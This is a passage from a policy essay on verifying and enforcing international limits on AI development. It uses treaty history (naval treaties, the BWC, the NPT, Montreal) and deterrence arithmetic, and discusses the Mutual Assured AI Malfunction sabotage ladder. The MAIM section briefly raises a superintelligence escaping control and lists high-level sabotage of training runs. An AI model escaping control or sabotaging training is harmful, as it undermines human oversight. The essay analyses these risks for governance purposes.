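The inspectors are equally good in every row. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, deterrence requires 67%, so the regime deters cheating only in the top two rows. A council that needs eight weeks to agree on a response can lose most of the benefit of inspections.

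Breakout time depends on what the rules let states keep. A country with 100,000 chips running ordinary AI services could switch them to a forbidden training run and finish 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Aarne and Petrie call this stock a "compute overhang" and warn that it could turn the collapse of an agreement into a sudden and very dangerous race. They consider building the rules into the chips instead, so that no government could change them alone. A state leaving the agreement would then have to manufacture new chips, which would give others time to react. But if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, it could train freely while its rivals' chips remained restricted. They conclude that agreements based on verification are probably more stable, since a victim of defection can respond at once.

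A state that withdraws openly does not have to hide anything, so better detection will not stop it. A notice period protects the other states if it is longer than the time they need to respond and the withdrawing state must keep admitting inspectors until it ends.

### Four treaties

| Treaty | Unmet interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | Japan wanted parity with the United States and Britain | Japan withdrew |
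| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union had no assurance that the United States was complying | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| NPT | North Korea wanted security from attack and the reactors it had been promised | North Korea cheated, then withdrew |
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries wanted help with the cost of new chemicals | China and India stayed out until the members agreed to pay |

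The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan keep about three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan accepted this partly because it could not win a building race, and partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks in London when the others refused it parity. The ratio had been just as unequal in 1922, so resentment of it does not explain the timing. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and announced its departure from the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaties had taken control of its navy. Japan accepted unequal terms until it felt stronger, and China might do the same with a cap that kept it in second place.

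The notice period did give Japan's rivals time. Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the treaty's size limit, in November 1937 and needed four years to finish it. States would not accept a notice period for AI long enough to give as much warning relative to how fast the technology advances.

The Soviet biological programme only partly fits the link between fear and secret cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the Soviet Union needed little fear to break a treaty that had no inspections. If the chance of detection is 5% and getting caught means a loss of 5, any gain above about 0.26 makes cheating worthwhile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated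 meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members of the treaty could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it announced that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly seeking equipment to enrich uranium. The United States confronted it about this in 2002, the oil shipments stopped, and in January 2003 North Korea left on one day's notice, claiming that it had served 89 of the required 90 days a decade earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

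North Korea's exit had other causes besides the late delivery of promised benefits. Its government feared an American attack, which no reactor could prevent, and it was looking for enrichment equipment while the 1994 deal was still in force. But the delays let it argue that Washington had broken the deal first. When a regime delivers benefits late, dishonest members can use the delay as an excuse to defect, and even honest members have a reason to do less.

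The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted members' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by wealthier countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs. The fund made joining cheaper for countries that already faced trade restrictions if they stayed out.

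Even so, some factories cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted and emissions fell. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay of about six years, but an AI regime might fail after six weeks. The protocol also had an easier task, because manufacturers were already developing replacements and no country could dominate the others by making refrigerants. Its combination of payments and trade restrictions should work well for smaller states, whose gain from cheating is mostly commercial, but it is much less likely to restrain a government that expects to win decisive power.

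### Giving up a weapon that has no substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a military substitute. A substitute keeps W in the inequality low, because a state that cheats gains little beyond what its other weapons already provide. If they are right, a limit on AI would be unprecedented, since no other technology can do what advanced AI is supposed to do.

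Their own cases support the claim. Britain could give up biological weapons because its analysts thought the weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where the superpowers had little use for them. It also restricted deployment, which a rival can observe and match faster than it can match years of development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have worked well, and the United States withdrew once missile defences looked more promising.

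Two later treaties also fit this pattern. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles while foreign inspectors watched, but both kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. The United States and Russia later destroyed their declared chemical weapons, but both still had nuclear weapons.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. In 1922 most admirals saw the battleship as the main measure of naval power, yet the three strongest navies scrapped existing ships and largely stopped building new ones for a decade. The same navies then competed in cruisers, which supporters of the claim can cite in reply. But almost any weapon has a partial substitute that can be identified in hindsight, so a claim that relies on such substitutes is very hard to disprove.

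The claim therefore holds for treaties that stop a technology altogether, but is weaker for treaties that cap it and leave every major power with substantial amounts. There is no precedent for a ban on advanced AI, but there is an imperfect one, which lasted about 14 years, for a cap that would leave both the United States and China with powerful models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap could make racing worse. It would hold several competitors close together just below the limit, each able to break out, whereas a leader far enough ahead might have no reason to cut corners. That is a real drawback, but a leader that nobody can catch is what China most wants to prevent, so the period before one emerged could be more dangerous than the cap.

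### What states would do without a regime

A state compares a proposed regime with its other options, which at present are racing, denying its rivals chips, and sabotaging their projects.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against racing because a state that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of what it builds. They warn that a state might also miscalculate, or enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an all-out American effort could create the competitor that its supporters fear.

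Racing is most attractive to whoever is ahead. Aarne and Petrie's formula can also be applied to the decision to join, with Q as the leader's chance of winning. If that chance is 80% and winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, the leader should join only if it thinks racing has more than about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe. A state that is behind can make the agreement more attractive to the leader by offering concessions.

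Export denial gives the United States another alternative that China lacks, but only for a time. Sytsma concludes that governments should use that time to develop safeguards and to control the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, those might include laboratory materials. A government that expects to win the race within a few years will see little reason to trade away its export controls while they still have value.

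### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If one state came close to building a superintelligence that could let it dominate the others or could escape control, its rivals would fear for their survival and disable the project before it succeeded. Each state can foresee this, so it has little reason to try.

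A saboteur has several options, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that it produces a poor model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Threats against targets unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities.

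They argue that defending data centres is impractical. One above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to maintain the standoff. They want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty kept each superpower vulnerable to attack. States threatened with sabotage might then accept inspections to show that a data centre was running consumer services and was not worth attacking.

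MAIM is attractive because it doesn't need a treaty or much trust, but critics doubt that the conditions it does depend on will hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and there may always be some who don't. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project needs. A project that needed only a few thousand chips would be far harder to find and disable. They also warn that acting on the threat risks escalation between nuclear powers, although they accept that racing does too.

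Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. No company can be sure of striking that balance, and any company would try to improve its security after an attack. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, though they expect AI development to be slower than in a race. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives, but Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that the standoff would take a lot of work to maintain.

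The victim's response adds to the danger. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation and reassuring the potential attacker. Threats of retaliation deter poorly when the victim cannot tell who attacked. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can look like an accident, and a state could blame its rival for a software bug.

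A version of MAIM with inspections, agreed limits on targets and a clear sequence of escalating responses would need much of what a security regime needs. MAIM is better understood as a possible last resort for enforcing a regime than as a substitute for one.

### Who would make the loss real

L is the loss a violator expects, which may be much smaller than the loss stated in the treaty. If a treaty threatens a loss of 50 but members impose it only one time in ten, L is 5. Threats to cut off trade or chips deter states, as threats of force do, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. But somebody has to be willing to impose the loss.

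Members could punish a smaller state by withholding chips, model access or money. No higher body can impose penalties on China or the United States, and both have vetoes on the Security Council. The main penalty for either would be that the other stopped complying too. This is quick and credible, but it restarts the race both wanted to avoid, so the injured state may prefer to overlook a small violation. If it does so repeatedly, its rival will learn that small violations go unpunished.

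Members should therefore agree on milder penalties in advance. An undeclared cluster might lead to closer inspection for a year, and a refused inspection to the suspension of licences to rent computing power. The defector also needs a way to regain good standing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, since a state caught with one secret data centre may have others.

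The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how to limit the use of a veto. If a participant formally complained that Iran was failing to comply, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI regime could likewise suspend benefits after a complaint unless members voted to continue them. The procedure worked against Iran, which has no veto, and even then Russia and China disputed that the sanctions were legally back in force.

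Heavier penalties also have a cost for states that comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an innocent state with probability f, that state expects to lose fL, and the condition for compliance becomes

(d − f) × L ≥ (1 − d) × W

If f is 10% and L is 50, an honest state expects to lose 5 through no fault of its own, which could be enough to keep it from joining. A regime with severe penalties therefore needs a second, independent check before imposing them.

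### Why durable agreements are harder to reach

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) showed that the expectation of many future dealings, which makes an agreement easier to keep, also makes it harder to reach. In its model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep the deal or break it. If the deal will last, its terms matter more, so each side has a stronger reason to hold out for better ones.

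Suppose a state loses 3 units of benefit for each year without an agreement, and that holding out would eventually win it terms worth 1 more unit a year. If the agreement will last two years, the better terms are worth 2 units in total, which is less than the state would lose from one year's delay. If it will last 20 years, they are worth 20 units, so the state could hold out for six years, losing 18, and still gain overall. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both may wait for the other to give in.

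A permanent cap on AI training would settle who stays ahead, so Washington and Beijing would fight over every detail while their developers kept training larger models. A one-year cap would be easier to sign, but a state that broke it would lose little future cooperation. Designers could reduce the problem by giving the parts of a regime different lifetimes. Duties to warn, admit inspectors and register chips could last indefinitely, because they favour neither side very much. The numerical limits could expire after two years unless members renewed them. A state would then have less reason to hold out over any one limit, and if a renewal failed, the permanent duties would still let members see what the others were doing.

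### Changing the result

A designer who finds that a state would cheat can raise the chance of detection, raise the loss, lower the gain or pay for compliance. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% and the loss is 5. The table shows how large each change would have to be to prevent cheating on its own. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Change | If the gain is 10 | If the gain is 100 |
|---|---|---|
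| Raise detection to | 67% | Just over 95% |
| Raise the loss to | 10 | 100 |
| Lower the gain to | 5 | 5 |
| Pay for compliance | 5 | 95 |

A payment that a state forfeits if it is caught cheating reduces the temptation to cheat as much as a penalty of the same size. Because payments make joining more attractive while penalties make it less attractive, payments are the better choice for states that might refuse to join, as long as somebody can afford them and the regime can stop them after a violation. The reactors promised to North Korea would have been more useful if they had arrived on time and in stages, with each stage depending on continued compliance.

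When the gain is 10, any one of these changes is feasible. When it is 100, none is realistic alone, so the designer has to combine them. Suppose better inspection and faster decisions raise the chance of timely detection to 80%, and other measures lower the gain from 100 to 40. With a loss of 5 and a payment of 5, the state's expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × (5 + 5) = 8 and its expected gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is just enough to deter it.

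Lowering the gain from defecting is the least familiar of these changes and probably the most important for the major powers. Good defences lower it, and so does a rival's ability to catch up quickly. A regime could preserve that ability by letting each power keep its research staff and a reserve of chips. The reserve would also shorten breakout times, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously.

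The effort needed to keep states from defecting varies greatly from rule to rule. A government that conceals an AI accident mostly avoids embarrassment. If it gains 2 when concealment succeeds and loses 5 when it is exposed, a 29% chance of exposure is enough to make it report. A state that breaks a cap on training may hope to gain decisive power, so the cap would need timely detection, penalties that members will actually impose, strong defences and something of value for the state that gives up its lead.
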